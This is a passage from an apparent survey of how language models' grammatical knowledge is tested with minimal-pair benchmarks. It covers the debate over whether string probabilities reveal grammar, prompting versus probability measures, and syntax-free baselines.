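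Models have improved greatly since GPT-2. Oba and Sugawara (2026) found in *CxMP* that models reach high accuracy on BLiMP early in training. In *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) report that twelve multilingual models averaged 98.5% on a newer set of English pairs with words like "ever" and "anymore". GPT-2 scored 78.9% on BLiMP's pairs with such words, though the sentences are different.

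### Better prediction, but not always better grammar

Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, kept the factorial design and expanded it to 34 test suites. Most suites had 20 to 30 sets of sentences, and nearly all were adapted from earlier work, including the experiments on garden paths, gaps and agreement. The researchers compared surprisal only at the word or phrase where the grammar should make a difference. In most suites, a model must also produce several results at once to succeed.

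In the sentence "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", readers first take "kicked" as something the child did, so "found" surprises them. A model gets credit for this item only if "found" is less surprising after "The child forgotten in the chaos", which doesn't allow that misreading, and also less surprising after "The child who was kicked in the chaos". Swapping "kicked" for "forgotten" must also make less difference when "who was" is present. Across the suites, random guessing meets such criteria about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a simple pair. The suites cover 16 of the 47 phenomena listed in the chapter summaries of an introductory syntax textbook.

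The main purpose was to compare these grammar scores with perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity converts the average surprisal per word into a number of equally likely options, so an average of 6 bits corresponds to a perplexity of 64, and lower is better. Hu and colleagues trained four kinds of neural network on 1, 5, 14 and 42 million words of news: an ordinary LSTM, an LSTM with a built-in leaning toward nested structure, an RNNG and a transformer with GPT-2's design. Lower perplexity did not reliably mean better grammar scores. The RNNG had a worse perplexity than the LSTM at every size (70 against 57 on the largest corpus), yet models that learned from parse trees, such as the RNNG, did better on grammar. One such model matched a purely sequential model trained on about 100 times as much text. The type of network affected the grammar score much more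 than the amount of text did.

This result is compatible with that of Gulordava and colleagues, whose better-predicting LSTMs were also better at agreement, because they compared networks of one type and the dissociation between prediction and grammar appears across types. It shows that perplexity cannot replace a test of grammar. However, Hu and colleagues used corpora of at most 42 million words, which are tiny by current standards, and tuned each network only lightly, so their result does not show that the dissociation would appear in a model trained on trillions of words.

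The suites became an online platform called SyntaxGym. *Assessing the Syntactic Capabilities of Transformer-based Multilingual Language Models* (2021) presents a Spanish version, with 11 adapted suites and 15 new ones. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses SyntaxGym in experiments that alter a model's internal states, but objects that "I know what the lion devoured a gazelle" is not yet ungrammatical when a model reads from left to right, because "with" could still follow and supply a gap. A model that shows little surprise at "a gazelle" may therefore be right. Wilcox and colleagues had noticed this problem, so they also added up surprisal over the whole clause. The 2026 paper also argues that 20 to 40 items per pattern are too few to reveal small improvements.

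### Other languages

Writing templates requires a linguist for every language. For MultiBLiMP, Jumelet and colleagues automated the work with treebanks and tables of word forms. Their program finds a subject and its verb in a real sentence and swaps the verb for a form with a different number, person or gender, which is meant to make the sentence ungrammatical. But the altered sentence may still be grammatical. In Turkish, a plural subject can take a singular verb, and usually does, so the test would wrongly penalize a model that preferred the singular. Jumelet and colleagues therefore counted how often subjects and verbs match in each language's treebank and used the counts to filter out pairs in which the altered sentence might be grammatical. When the subject comes first, Dutch plural subjects have plural verbs 98.9% of the time and Turkish ones only 16.1% of the time.

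The method that lets MultiBLiMP cover 101 languages limits it to testing agreement. Smaller projects test grammar in more depth. In *Controlled Evaluation of Grammatical Knowledge in Mandarin Chinese Language Models*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2021) wrote their sentences by hand and extended the four-way design to classifiers, the words that Mandarin puts between a number and a noun. They paired the classifiers for songs and albums with the nouns "song" and "album" in all four combinations.

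*Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Kryvosheieva and Levy, 2024) tested models on Swahili, which sorts nouns into 18 classes and makes verbs and adjectives agree with them. In the Swahili for "The houses of these old scientists are red", "red" must take the prefix for houses, not the one for scientists. The models averaged 50.4% on Swahili, no better than guessing, compared with 74.1% on Basque verbs and 87.3% on Hindi verbs. Even the best model reached only about 60% on Swahili. These models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

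Models still show weak spots on more recent suites. BLiMPPI covers words like "anymore" in 33 languages. To make the unacceptable sentence in each pair, a program takes a real sentence such as "She does not drink milk anymore" and removes the negation, or whatever else makes the word acceptable. Güven and colleagues found that models had the most trouble in languages with less training text, and with pairs that a counting model also gets wrong. Even in Dutch, a well-known language, the average was 88.8%.

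*BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) covers 50 phenomena in Romanian, for which linguists wrote about ten sentence pairs each. The 260 speakers who judged the pairs chose the intended sentence 96% of the time, and four pretrained models did so 82% to 92% of the time. The same models scored 94% to 98% on MultiBLiMP's Romanian pairs, which test agreement. This suggests that a high agreement score can overstate how well a model knows the rest of the grammar.

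Oba and Sugawara's suite, CxMP, tests meaning rather than form. Anyone who understands "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" knows that helping Emma would be harder. The suite's 43,000 items cover nine constructions of this kind and test whether a model gives the correct inference a higher probability than the incorrect one. OpenAI's GPT-5 interpreted most of the constructions correctly, although Oba and Sugawara had to test it through prompts because they had no access to its probabilities. Open models with 70 billion parameters still failed on some constructions.

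### Who checks the pairs?

All of these benchmarks depend on correct labels, which are easy to get wrong. When Güven and colleagues asked speakers to review samples from BLiMPPI, they rejected 30% of the English pairs, often because the altered sentence had a grammatical reading. The samples deliberately included the pairs on which models did worst, so the error rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower. The team corrected or dropped the bad items. Such checks are slow and expensive, and for many languages it is hard to find enough speakers, whereas a language model could review the pairs in minutes.

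Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested the effect of using language models to validate minimal pairs. They used the 348 BLiMP pairs with about 20 individual judgments available for each, and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French with 12 judgments each. They counted a pair as bad if no more than half of the people chose the intended sentence, which gave 19 bad pairs in English and 112 in French. Three commercial models then validated every pair, either by choosing the better sentence or by rating each sentence separately.

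On the English pairs, the models that chose between sentences agreed with the human majority 93.7% to 95.3% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But only 5.5% of the pairs are bad, so a validator that approved every label without reading it would score about as well. The models caught between 9% and 20% of the bad pairs, while a single human judge caught 47%. All of the validators approved "James is pleasant to flee from" over "James is apt to flee from", on which people had split evenly. Rating the sentences separately caught more bad pairs but also rejected many good ones. These percentages are rough because there are only 19 bad English pairs, and Tang and Qu call their main English comparison with human panels a "weak pass".

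The good pairs that the validators rejected are the more serious problem. Tang and Qu scored ten open language models on both datasets. Among the pairs that people supported, the models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those that the chosen validator (Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, rating sentences separately) had rejected than on those it had accepted. The gap was in the same direction for every combination of validator and tested model. The models also scored 13.7 points lower on pairs that one human judge rejected, so difficult sentences explain part of the gap, but not all of it. Language models seem to share weaknesses, and a validator with the same weakness as the model under test rejects the items that would reveal it.

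Deleting the rejected pairs raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random pairs changed nothing. In French, the validator removed 426 pairs, only 85 of them bad, and left 27 bad ones in. Tang and Qu then set every detail of the procedure in advance and repeated it on Dutch, where the rejected pairs were 13.4 points harder. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed under any filter. A benchmark cleaned by a language model could thus still show which of two models is better at grammar, but it would make both look closer to human speakers than they are.

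## What does it show when a model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability?

Targeted syntactic evaluation rests on the inference that a model has learned something about grammar if it gives the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability. Some linguists reject this inference because a language model learns to estimate how likely a string is, and a likely string need not be grammatical.

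*Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Katzir, 2023) replies to Steven Piantadosi's proposal that models such as GPT-3 can serve as theories of human linguistic cognition. People can tell when a sentence is odd but correct, or common but wrong. Katzir argues that a language model cannot, because all its judgments are based on likelihood. Katzir gave GPT-4 the beginning "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. GPT-4 chose "are", which is frequent but doesn't agree with "duck", over "destroys", which is unexpected but grammatical. Katzir grants that later models may get such examples right, but thinks they would still not distinguish whether a sentence is correct from whether it is likely.

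According to Katzir, generative linguists keep probabilities out of the grammar because nobody has found a rule in syntax or semantics that is sensitive to them. If probabilities were part of the grammar, some rules should be. A learner could still use probabilities to work out which grammar is the right one.

Katzir also argues that a model's mistakes are unlike a tired speaker's. People who make an agreement error will often correct it when they reread the sentence, but a model's error comes from what it knows, so more time doesn't help. Katzir's example is "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang". Asked what the mouse did, GPT-3.5 answered that the sentence was nonsensical, and repeated this when told to think longer. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) makes the broader claim that human language is a computational system that works fundamentally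 differently from probabilistic analysis of word strings.

Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, reasoned that if probability reveals grammaticality, there should be a surprisal cut-off with grammatical sentences below it and ungrammatical ones above. In published data from two versions of GPT-3, the best possible cut-off classified 60% of the sentences correctly for one version and 58% for the other, where guessing would give about 50%. For 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the best cut-offs got between 55% and 61%, both on the same test sentences and on BLiMP. People can notice that "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is wrong without comparing it to another sentence, and the paper argues that a model that needs the comparison already differs from them.

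### Where a string's probability comes from

Hardly anyone disputes that grammatical and ungrammatical strings overlap in probability. Chomsky predicted in 1957 that a list of strings ranked by probability would mix grammatical and ungrammatical ones throughout. Hu and colleagues argue that this should happen even with a model that has learned the grammar well, and that comparing minimal pairs can still reveal what it has learned.

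Their argument starts from how text comes about. A writer has a message to convey and usually puts it into words grammatically, but sometimes makes an error. The probability of a string s is the sum over all the ways it could have arisen:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum runs over every message m and two values of g, which is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if the writer makes an error. P(m) is the probability that someone wants to convey m, P(g | m) is the probability of expressing it with or without an error, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that the result is the string s.

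To keep the mathematics simple, Hu and colleagues assume that every message has exactly one grammatical wording. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" therefore count as different messages. Nearly all the probability of a grammatical string then comes from one message, m*, expressed correctly. If ε (epsilon) is the small probability of an error, this gives

P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m*)

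A grammatical string can also be produced by mistake, for instance when somebody who means several moons writes "The moon emerges". Hu and colleagues leave such mistakes out of the string's probability, assuming that no much more common message could produce one of the strings of interest through a slip.

An ungrammatical string can arise only through an error. In the error model, a writer strays from the correct wording in steps. Each step has a probability of about ε, and at each step there are K different errors to make. A particular string one step away therefore has a probability of about ε/K, and one two steps away about (ε/K)². For an ungrammatical string s′ that is one error away from the correct wording of m*,

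P(s′) ≈ (ε/K) × P(m*)

Dividing the first probability by the second cancels P(m*), so the ratio doesn't depend on how common the message is. The ratio is (1 − ε) × K/ε, or roughly K/ε when errors are rare.

The ratio is only approximate because, in the full derivation, the last factor in P(s′) is the combined probability of all messages whose correct wording is one error away. "The moon emerge" could be a slip for "The moon emerges" or for "The moons emerge", so both messages add to its probability. The ratio is close to K/ε only if one of these messages is far more probable than the others.

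The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. One sentence in 100 contains an error (ε = 0.01), and there are 20 possible errors (K = 20), so K/ε is 2,000. A message about an unnamed woman is 10,000 times as common as the same message about someone called Cordelia. Probabilities are in trillionths, except in the third column.

| Sentence | Probability of the message | Chance of wording it this way | Probability of the string |
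|---|---|---|---|
| She went to the store herself | 10,000 | 0.99 | 9,900 |
| He went to the store herself | 10,000 | 0.0005 | 5 |
| Cordelia went to the store herself | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Cordelia went to the store himself | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The first two sentences are a matched pair, and so are the last two. In both pairs the grammatical sentence is 1,980 times as probable as the other, although the sentences about Cordelia are far rarer. But "He went to the store herself" is about five times as probable as "Cordelia went to the store herself". A model with exactly these probabilities would fail that comparison even though it prefers the grammatical sentence in both matched pairs. In general, the grammatical sentence is more probable unless its message is more than about K/ε times rarer than the other sentence's message.

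With these probabilities, no cut-off can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, because any cut-off low enough to accept "Cordelia went to the store herself" also accepts "He went to the store herself". Sentence length is also a problem. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so only finitely many strings can be more probable than a given ungrammatical one. Grammatical sentences can be any length, so infinitely many of them are less probable than that ungrammatical string.

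Katzir's duck example has the same flaw as the comparison between Cordelia and "he". "Are" and "destroys" differ in number, but also in how likely people are to want to say them. Matched comparisons would pair "is" with "are" and "destroys" with "destroy". GPT-4 might have failed those too, but its answer to Katzir's question doesn't show whether it would have.

Another explanation, from Leivada and colleagues, is that models prefer grammatical sentences because the training text contains more of them. In Hu and colleagues' account, grammatical strings are also abundant, because writers mostly follow the grammar. Researchers still dispute what a model must learn to predict this. Memorizing sentences isn't enough, since the LSTMs of Gulordava and colleagues chose the right verb in nonsense sentences made from random words. Still, Hu and colleagues' derivation describes text and any model that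 has learned its probabilities accurately. It doesn't show that the model represents messages and rules separately, and models with no grammar at all can get many pairs right.

### Testing the account on 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. For each language, they used an older, smaller model and a newer, larger one. The English models were GPT-2 and Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters.

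If a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammaticality, a grammatical sentence with a high probability should have an ungrammatical partner with a relatively high probability. If it depended on grammaticality alone, all ungrammatical sentences should have about the same probability, close to zero. Hu and colleagues found a strong correlation between the probabilities of paired sentences in every collection they tested, including one of implausible sentences. They also sorted the pairs by similarity of meaning, as measured by a separate model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. As predicted, the correlation generally weakened as the meanings diverged. The correlation is a fairly easy test to pass, however, since almost any model will give similar probabilities to two sentences that share all but one word.

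Comparing the models with people is a stricter test. Hu and colleagues used 1,883 English pairs that earlier researchers had collected from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. People had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. If the effect of the message cancels within a pair, the difference in ratings and the difference in log probability should both reflect how serious the error is, so they should correlate.

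Some published pairs are unsuitable because their sentences are too different. One contains a sentence about apples that "fell just a short fall to the lower deck" and the sentence "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Hu and colleagues removed the quarter of pairs whose sentences differed most in wording. Among the rest, differences in human judgments correlated with differences in model probability in both languages. The correlation was weaker for less closely matched pairs in English, but not clearly in Chinese. Possible reasons are that the Chinese pairs varied less in how closely they matched, and that the model used to compare their meanings was less accurate.

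The third prediction was that probabilities would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once the pairs were broken up. Hu and colleagues tested this by pooling the sentences and calculating the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical one scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models never exceeded 75%. Four corrections for sentence length or word frequency did not solve the problem, although the two that averaged over sentence length did best. Within pairs, the same models were right about 80% of the time.

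This result deals with the threshold objection, but it doesn't show that the models know grammar, because a model that knew no grammar would also separate the sentences poorly. Poor separation doesn't show that a model lacks grammatical knowledge either, so the evidence for that knowledge has to come from matched pairs.

Hu and colleagues are puzzled that language models almost always write grammatical text, yet their probabilities separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones so poorly. The error model may explain part of this. In that model, ungrammatical strings together account for only about ε of the total probability, so a language model will seldom generate one. A test set in which half the sentences are ungrammatical gives them far more weight than they have in ordinary text.

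People can judge whether a single sentence is grammatical, however, and the argument doesn't explain how a model could. The model might use something other than the string's probability, such as a signal in its hidden states. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) examines this possibility.

### Any verb, or only the likely ones?

If the message cancels, a model that has learned agreement should choose the right form of an unlikely verb as reliably as that of a likely one. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM did not, since its accuracy varied from verb to verb. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) noted that most agreement tests use only a handful of verbs. Such tests don't show whether the model can give the right form of any verb, or whether a verb that the model itself produces at that point will have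 the right form. The paper calls the first systematicity and the second likely behavior.

Suppose English had only the verbs "be" and "exist", and a model gave these probabilities after "The keys to the cabinet": "are" 0.6, "is" 0.1, "exist" 0.1 and "exists" 0.2. The model would get a perfect score on a test that used only "be", but a test of systematicity should give it 50%, because it gives "exists" a higher probability than "exist". If the model sampled the next word from these probabilities, the word would have the right form 70% of the time.

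Newman and colleagues defined a measure for each question. The equally weighted score is the share of verbs for which the right form is more probable than the wrong one. The model-weighted score is the total probability of the right forms divided by the total probability of the right and wrong forms together. They began with 3,562 verbs and kept those whose two forms were each a single entry in a model's vocabulary, which left 980 to 1,265 verbs per model.

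The table gives some of their results in percent for GPT-2 and BERT, a model trained to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides. The "usual" score uses the few verbs in the original templates.

| Example | GPT-2, usual | GPT-2, equally weighted | GPT-2, model-weighted | BERT, usual | BERT, equally weighted | BERT, model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author laughs | 100 | 86 | 90 | 100 | 94 | 99 |
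| The bankers knew the officer smiles | 89 | 65 | 96 | 89 | 67 | 92 |
| The farmer near the parents smiles | 96 | 76 | 84 | 93 | 83 | 91 |
| BLiMP's agreement pairs | 91 | 75 | 82 | 90 | 73 | 81 |

The equally weighted scores are almost always lower than the usual ones, so tests with few verbs make models look more systematic than they are. The model-weighted scores cannot be compared directly with the others because they average probabilities instead of counting right and wrong choices.

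Some of GPT-2's apparent mistakes are not real ones, because it reads only from left to right and "The officer experience" could be the start of "The officer experience is overwhelming". But this ambiguity can't arise when a phrase separates the subject from the verb, and GPT-2 still lost 20 points on such sentences.

The errors were concentrated among unlikely verbs. When a relative clause came between subject and verb, BERT scored above 94% on the verbs that made up the top 90% of its probability, and below 80% on those in the bottom 0.001%. The usual test could also give too low a score. In "The senators that the skater ___ are young", BERT gave "like" a higher probability than "likes", which lowered its score because "like" was one of the test's three verbs. Yet the verbs to which it gave the highest probability there, such as "meets" and "sees", had the right form.

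So for these models, the message did not cancel completely, and whether they followed the grammar depended partly on how likely the word was. This lends some support to Katzir, although the models did worst on verbs they would almost never produce. These models all date from before 2020, so their scores are weak evidence of how systematic current models are.

### When usage and the rule book disagree

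Hu and colleagues' argument holds only if the model has learned the probabilities of text accurately and errors are rare. These conditions seem to fail in some Ukrainian examples. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,444 minimal pairs, with the correct sentence in each pair chosen based on published reference works.

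Standard Ukrainian has a special form of a name for addressing a person. To ask a man called Oleh to come in, you say "Olezhe, zaidy", not "Oleh, zaidy". The models gave the correct sentence the higher probability in only 15.3% of such pairs, which is far worse than guessing. They scored 95.1% on subject-verb agreement. The correct sentence is at a disadvantage because its form of the name is longer, but correcting for length raised the score to only 32.3%.

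The more likely reason is that the models had seen too little Ukrainian. The 16 models without special Ukrainian training averaged 7.9%, while the three with it scored between 51% and 58%. With the length correction, one of those three reached 95%.

The models handled most expressions modeled on Russian well but failed on a few where Ukrainians commonly use the form that the handbooks reject. For "raise an issue", the handbooks recommend "porushyty pytannia", but many people write "pidniaty pytannia". The multilingual models gave the recommended phrase the higher probability only 16% of the time, and the models with extra Ukrainian training only 25%. Babarytskyi and colleagues think that training on more Ukrainian text removes errors that are merely colloquial, but not ones that have become established in writing.

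In such cases the model may have learned usage accurately and still fail the test. Whether it has failed at grammar depends on what "grammar" means. Linguists usually mean the system speakers have in their heads, and for someone who always says "pidniaty pytannia", the phrase is not an error. String probabilities are better evidence about speakers' grammar than about the rules in a handbook.

### Asking the model instead

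Many researchers have asked models directly whether a sentence is grammatical, as linguists ask speakers. In 2023 Dentella, Günther and Leivada had 80 people and three OpenAI models (two versions of GPT-3 and ChatGPT) judge whether sentences were correct. Leivada and colleagues write that people did better, particularly at recognizing ungrammatical sentences. The models tended to answer "yes" regardless of the sentence, and they often changed their answer when the question was repeated. The two GPT-3 models were right 59% and 56% of the time.

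That same year, Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared such prompting with probability measurements and concluded that prompting underestimates what a model knows. In 2024 they and three colleagues retested the models in Dentella's study by arranging its sentences into minimal pairs and comparing their probabilities. They reported performance at or near the maximum, including for a model that had scored barely better than chance when prompted.

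The two sides still disagree about which result matters. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object that the re-test replaced absolute judgments about single sentences with relative judgments about pairs, and that it added new sentences. They call it a double standard to test people one way and models another. Hu and colleagues answer that a fair test takes account of how its subject works, because a procedure that adds difficulty for only people or only models will exaggerate the difference between them.

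Much of this conflict disappears once the claims are stated narrowly. Dentella, Günther and Leivada say they claimed only that these models do not judge sentences as people do, which probabilities can't refute. The re-test is evidence that the models had picked up the grammatical contrasts, and they could have done so and still answered questions badly. Neither result supports a general claim about whether the models are "human-like" in grammar. Leivada and colleagues make a similar point, comparing a model that does well on one task to a clock that happens to show the right time.

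Newer models are much better at the judgment task. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, ChatGPT-4 was right 80.3% of the time and people 76.1%. It did better than people on grammatical sentences but was still worse on ungrammatical ones. The human score also shows that absolute judgments are not effortless for people.

Hu and Michael Frank reported in 2024 that the gap between results from prompting and from probabilities shrinks as models get larger. Their explanation was that a judgment task requires a model not only to know the grammar but also to understand the question and answer in the right form, which small models have trouble doing. This explanation is close to Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, which Katzir says language models lack. If a model's probabilities favor the grammatical sentence but its answer does not, the answer alone is a poor guide to what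 the model has learned.

### Answers that depend on the order

Babarytskyi and colleagues asked 19 models which of two Ukrainian sentences, labeled with letters, conformed to the standard. They asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the sentences. Ten of the models chose the same sentence both times in fewer than 5% of pairs, whereas a model picking letters at random would do so in about half. These ten models almost always chose the same letter, regardless of which sentence it labeled.

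Size did not prevent this problem, since a model with 12 billion parameters had it for every pair. Instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests, did help. All four models that chose the same sentence in more than 60% of pairs had received this training. But it did not improve the probability scores, which averaged 67.2% for the tuned multilingual models and 70.2% for the untuned ones. Instruction tuning seems to have taught models to answer the question without teaching them more grammar.

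When a model favors one letter, its prompted score can still reflect which sentence is correct, because the score is averaged over both orders of the two sentences. Babarytskyi and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the score of such a model measures only its preference for the letter. Suppose a model favors the letter A by 5 bits regardless of content, and the correct sentence by 1 bit. When the correct sentence is A, it wins by 6 bits, and when it is B, it loses by 4. The model answers "A" both times, but averaging cancels out the preference for A and leaves 1 bit in favor of the correct sentence. One 12-billion-parameter model chose the same sentence in both orders in only 19% of pairs, yet its averaged score was 84.6%. Its probabilities for the two letters apparently contained information about which sentence was right, even though its answers were nearly useless.

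For the four models that answered consistently, prompting and string probabilities largely agreed. Three showed no significant difference between the two methods, and the fourth did slightly better with string probabilities.

### When prompting does better

In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) found that prompting works better than string probabilities for some large models. He studied focus, the use of stress to mark what matters in a sentence. If Mary gave one book to her teacher and another to a friend, and nothing else to anyone, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Both sentences are grammatical and only the context determines which is true, so the task tests knowledge of meaning as well as form.

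Pasternak wrote 282 pairs and marked the stress in eight ways, such as capitals, bold and italics. He tested 17 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. For each pair, he compared the probabilities of the two sentences in context, asked the model to choose between them, and asked a yes-or-no question about each sentence. Like Babarytskyi and colleagues, he presented the choices in both orders and combined the results.

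String probabilities gave above-chance results for every model and, as earlier work would suggest, beat prompting in the small models. But in some of the larger models, forced-choice prompts did much better, reaching 95.3% in the largest version of Google's Gemma 4. Yes-or-no questions generally worked less well than forced choices, which matters for the dispute with Leivada and colleagues because only the yes-or-no questions require an absolute judgment.

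Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely put a word in bold or capitals without a reason, so both sentences in a pair are improbable for a reason unrelated to what is being tested, and this disturbs the comparison. In a forced choice the marked sentences are part of the question, so it matters less that the model would not have written them. To test this, he replaced the familiar markers with random symbols, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". Accuracy fell for both methods, but usually less for the forced choice. The forced choice now significantly beat string probabilities in twelve combinations of model and question wording, up from five. String probabilities were still better than chance for every model, so the models had learned something more general than what bold type means.

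Pasternak discusses a 2025 study by Siyuan Song, Hu and Kyle Mahowald, who found no sign that models consult their own string probabilities when they judge sentences. This doesn't settle which method reveals a model's knowledge of language. One reading is that a model's judgments draw on facts about language it picked up from text, much as it might know a bread recipe, while string probabilities reflect the knowledge it uses to write. Pasternak prefers to liken prompting to comprehension and string probabilities to production, since a model may process a sentence it reads differently from one it writes. He also notes that the 2025 conclusion rests on not finding an effect, which is weaker evidence than finding one.

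## Can a model pass grammar tests by other means than grammar?

Very different procedures can produce the same answers on a grammar test. This table shows whether each of four rules would choose "is" or "are" after five sentence beginnings. Under the first rule, the verb agrees with the subject, as English grammar requires. Under the other three, it agrees with the first noun, agrees with the noun nearest to the verb, or is plural whenever any earlier noun is plural.

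| Beginning | Subject | First noun | Nearest noun | Any plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key | is | is | is | is |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | are | is | are |
| The key to the cabinets | is | is | are | are |
| Behind the doors, the key | is | are | is | are |
| Behind the doors, the key to the cabinets | is | are | are | are |

Three of the four rules would get a perfect score on a test with only "The key" and "The keys to the cabinet". Adding "The key to the cabinets" still leaves the first-noun rule with a perfect score, but it fails on something like "Behind the doors, the key". A critic could then suggest that the model follows the first noun without a preposition in front of it, which gets all five right. That rule fails at the inner verb of "The keys that the guard carries", but another rule will fit that case too. Linzen and Baroni point out that any finite set of training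 examples fits infinitely many generalizations, and the same is true of test sentences.

A model could pass BLiMP's agreement tests by making the verb agree with the first noun. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues point out that the subject is right next to the verb in four of the six agreement paradigms. The other two put a distracting noun in between, but the subject is still the first noun. Linzen and Baroni cite evidence that LSTMs do give too much weight to the first noun, even when it is not the head of the subject.

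### Baselines without syntax

One safeguard is to give the same test to a system that cannot have learned syntax, as Linzen and colleagues did in 2016 with networks that received only the nouns. If that system passes, then passing the test is not evidence that a model has learned syntax.

Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, applied this check to a 2019 experiment by Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen. The experiment was based on priming, a finding from psycholinguistics that people who have just read sentences with a certain structure find further sentences with that structure less surprising. Prasad and colleagues measured an LSTM's surprisal on 50 test sentences, trained it a little further on 20 sentences of one type, and measured again. They used seven types, such as "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers" and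 "The baker that baked the cake impressed the customers". Surprisal fell more when the extra training sentences and the test sentences were of the same type, which they took as evidence that the LSTMs represent the difference in structure.

Kodner and Gupta first repeated this experiment with a model that only counts sequences of up to four words. It showed the same pattern for six of the seven types. They then took the original study's LSTMs, which had already learned from ordinary text, and gave them the extra training on sentences with the words in random order, but kept the test sentences in normal order. Scrambled sentences have almost no structure to learn from, yet the pattern again appeared for six of the seven types.

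Word order and vocabulary could both have helped. "That the" often occurs in sentences like the one about the cake and never in sentences like the one about the baker. Prasad and colleagues also required their sentences to make sense, so the verbs in sentences of one type may have resembled each other.

Both baselines showed smaller effects than the original LSTMs, but they still met Prasad and colleagues' criterion, which set no minimum effect size. This is a good reason to distrust the criterion. It is weaker support for Kodner and Gupta's further claim that LSTMs lack syntax, because the larger effect in the original study still needs an explanation. Kodner and Gupta suspect that word order and vocabulary together account for all of it, because each baseline was strong where the other was weak, but they did not test a model that combined the two.

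Vázquez Martínez and colleagues extended the check to whole benchmarks in response to Warstadt and Bowman, who argued that success by a model with no advantage over a child is more informative than failure, because it proves that such a learner is possible. The proof only works if a model can't pass the test without grammar. So they trained two five-word counting models on transcripts of conversations with children, one on the words and one on part-of-speech labels. They compared these with BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on the same transcripts, using Zorro, a benchmark like BLiMP with a child's vocabulary. On 11 of Zorro's 23 paradigms, at least one counting model beat BabyBERTa.

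They also wrote a simple rule by hand for each paradigm, based only on the presence or position of words. For example, choosing the sentence whose third-to-last word is "the" solves one of Zorro's island paradigms perfectly. The rules averaged 94.0% on Zorro and 84.4% on BLiMP, where GPT-2 had scored 81.5%.

The handwritten rules are weaker evidence against the tests than they look. Their inventors could see the test, while a language model trained on ordinary text has no reason to learn that a good sentence has "the" in third-last place. A shortcut is a serious rival explanation only if it also helps to predict ordinary text. The first-noun rule does, and so do the short word sequences that a counting model stores. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues claim only that the scores make it hard to rule out that language models use their rules.

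They recommended also testing models on a collection of sentences from linguistics articles and a textbook, which has 519 sentence types, eight sentences of each type, and ratings from many speakers. Here too, a model that counted three-word sequences matched BabyBERTa once they corrected its scores for sentence length and word frequency. They also found that people rated the eight sentences of a type similarly, with an average spread of 0.29 standard deviations, while the neural models' scores had a spread of 0.45 or more. This second comparison is harder to interpret, because Hu and colleagues argue that a string's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar. If so, probabilities should vary among the eight sentences even in a model with perfect grammar.

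Baselines also help in interpreting current scores. Güven and colleagues report one for every language in their test of words like "anymore". In Finnish, twelve large multilingual models averaged 90.9%, but a model based on counts of five-word sequences scored 89.5%. In Dutch, the large models averaged 88.8% and the counting model only 60.2%. The Dutch result is much better evidence that the large models have learned something beyond short word sequences, even though their score was slightly lower.

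### What the gap experiments left out

Wilcox and colleagues tested gaps with a factorial design, which cancels out general effects of word frequency and so is harder to pass by accident. They concluded that two LSTMs, Google's and Gulordava's, linked fillers to gaps and had learned several island constraints. Chaves (2020), in *What Don't RNN Language Models Learn About Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, applied the same measure to the same models, using sentences that anyone who had mastered the construction should also handle. He argued that the models had more likely picked up surface regularities.

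A filler can determine the form of a distant verb, as "which lawyers" does with "were" in "They wondered which lawyers I think you said were upset". Da Costa and Chaves tested this with up to four levels of embedded clauses, and neither LSTM consistently assigned lower surprisal to the matching verb than to the wrong one.

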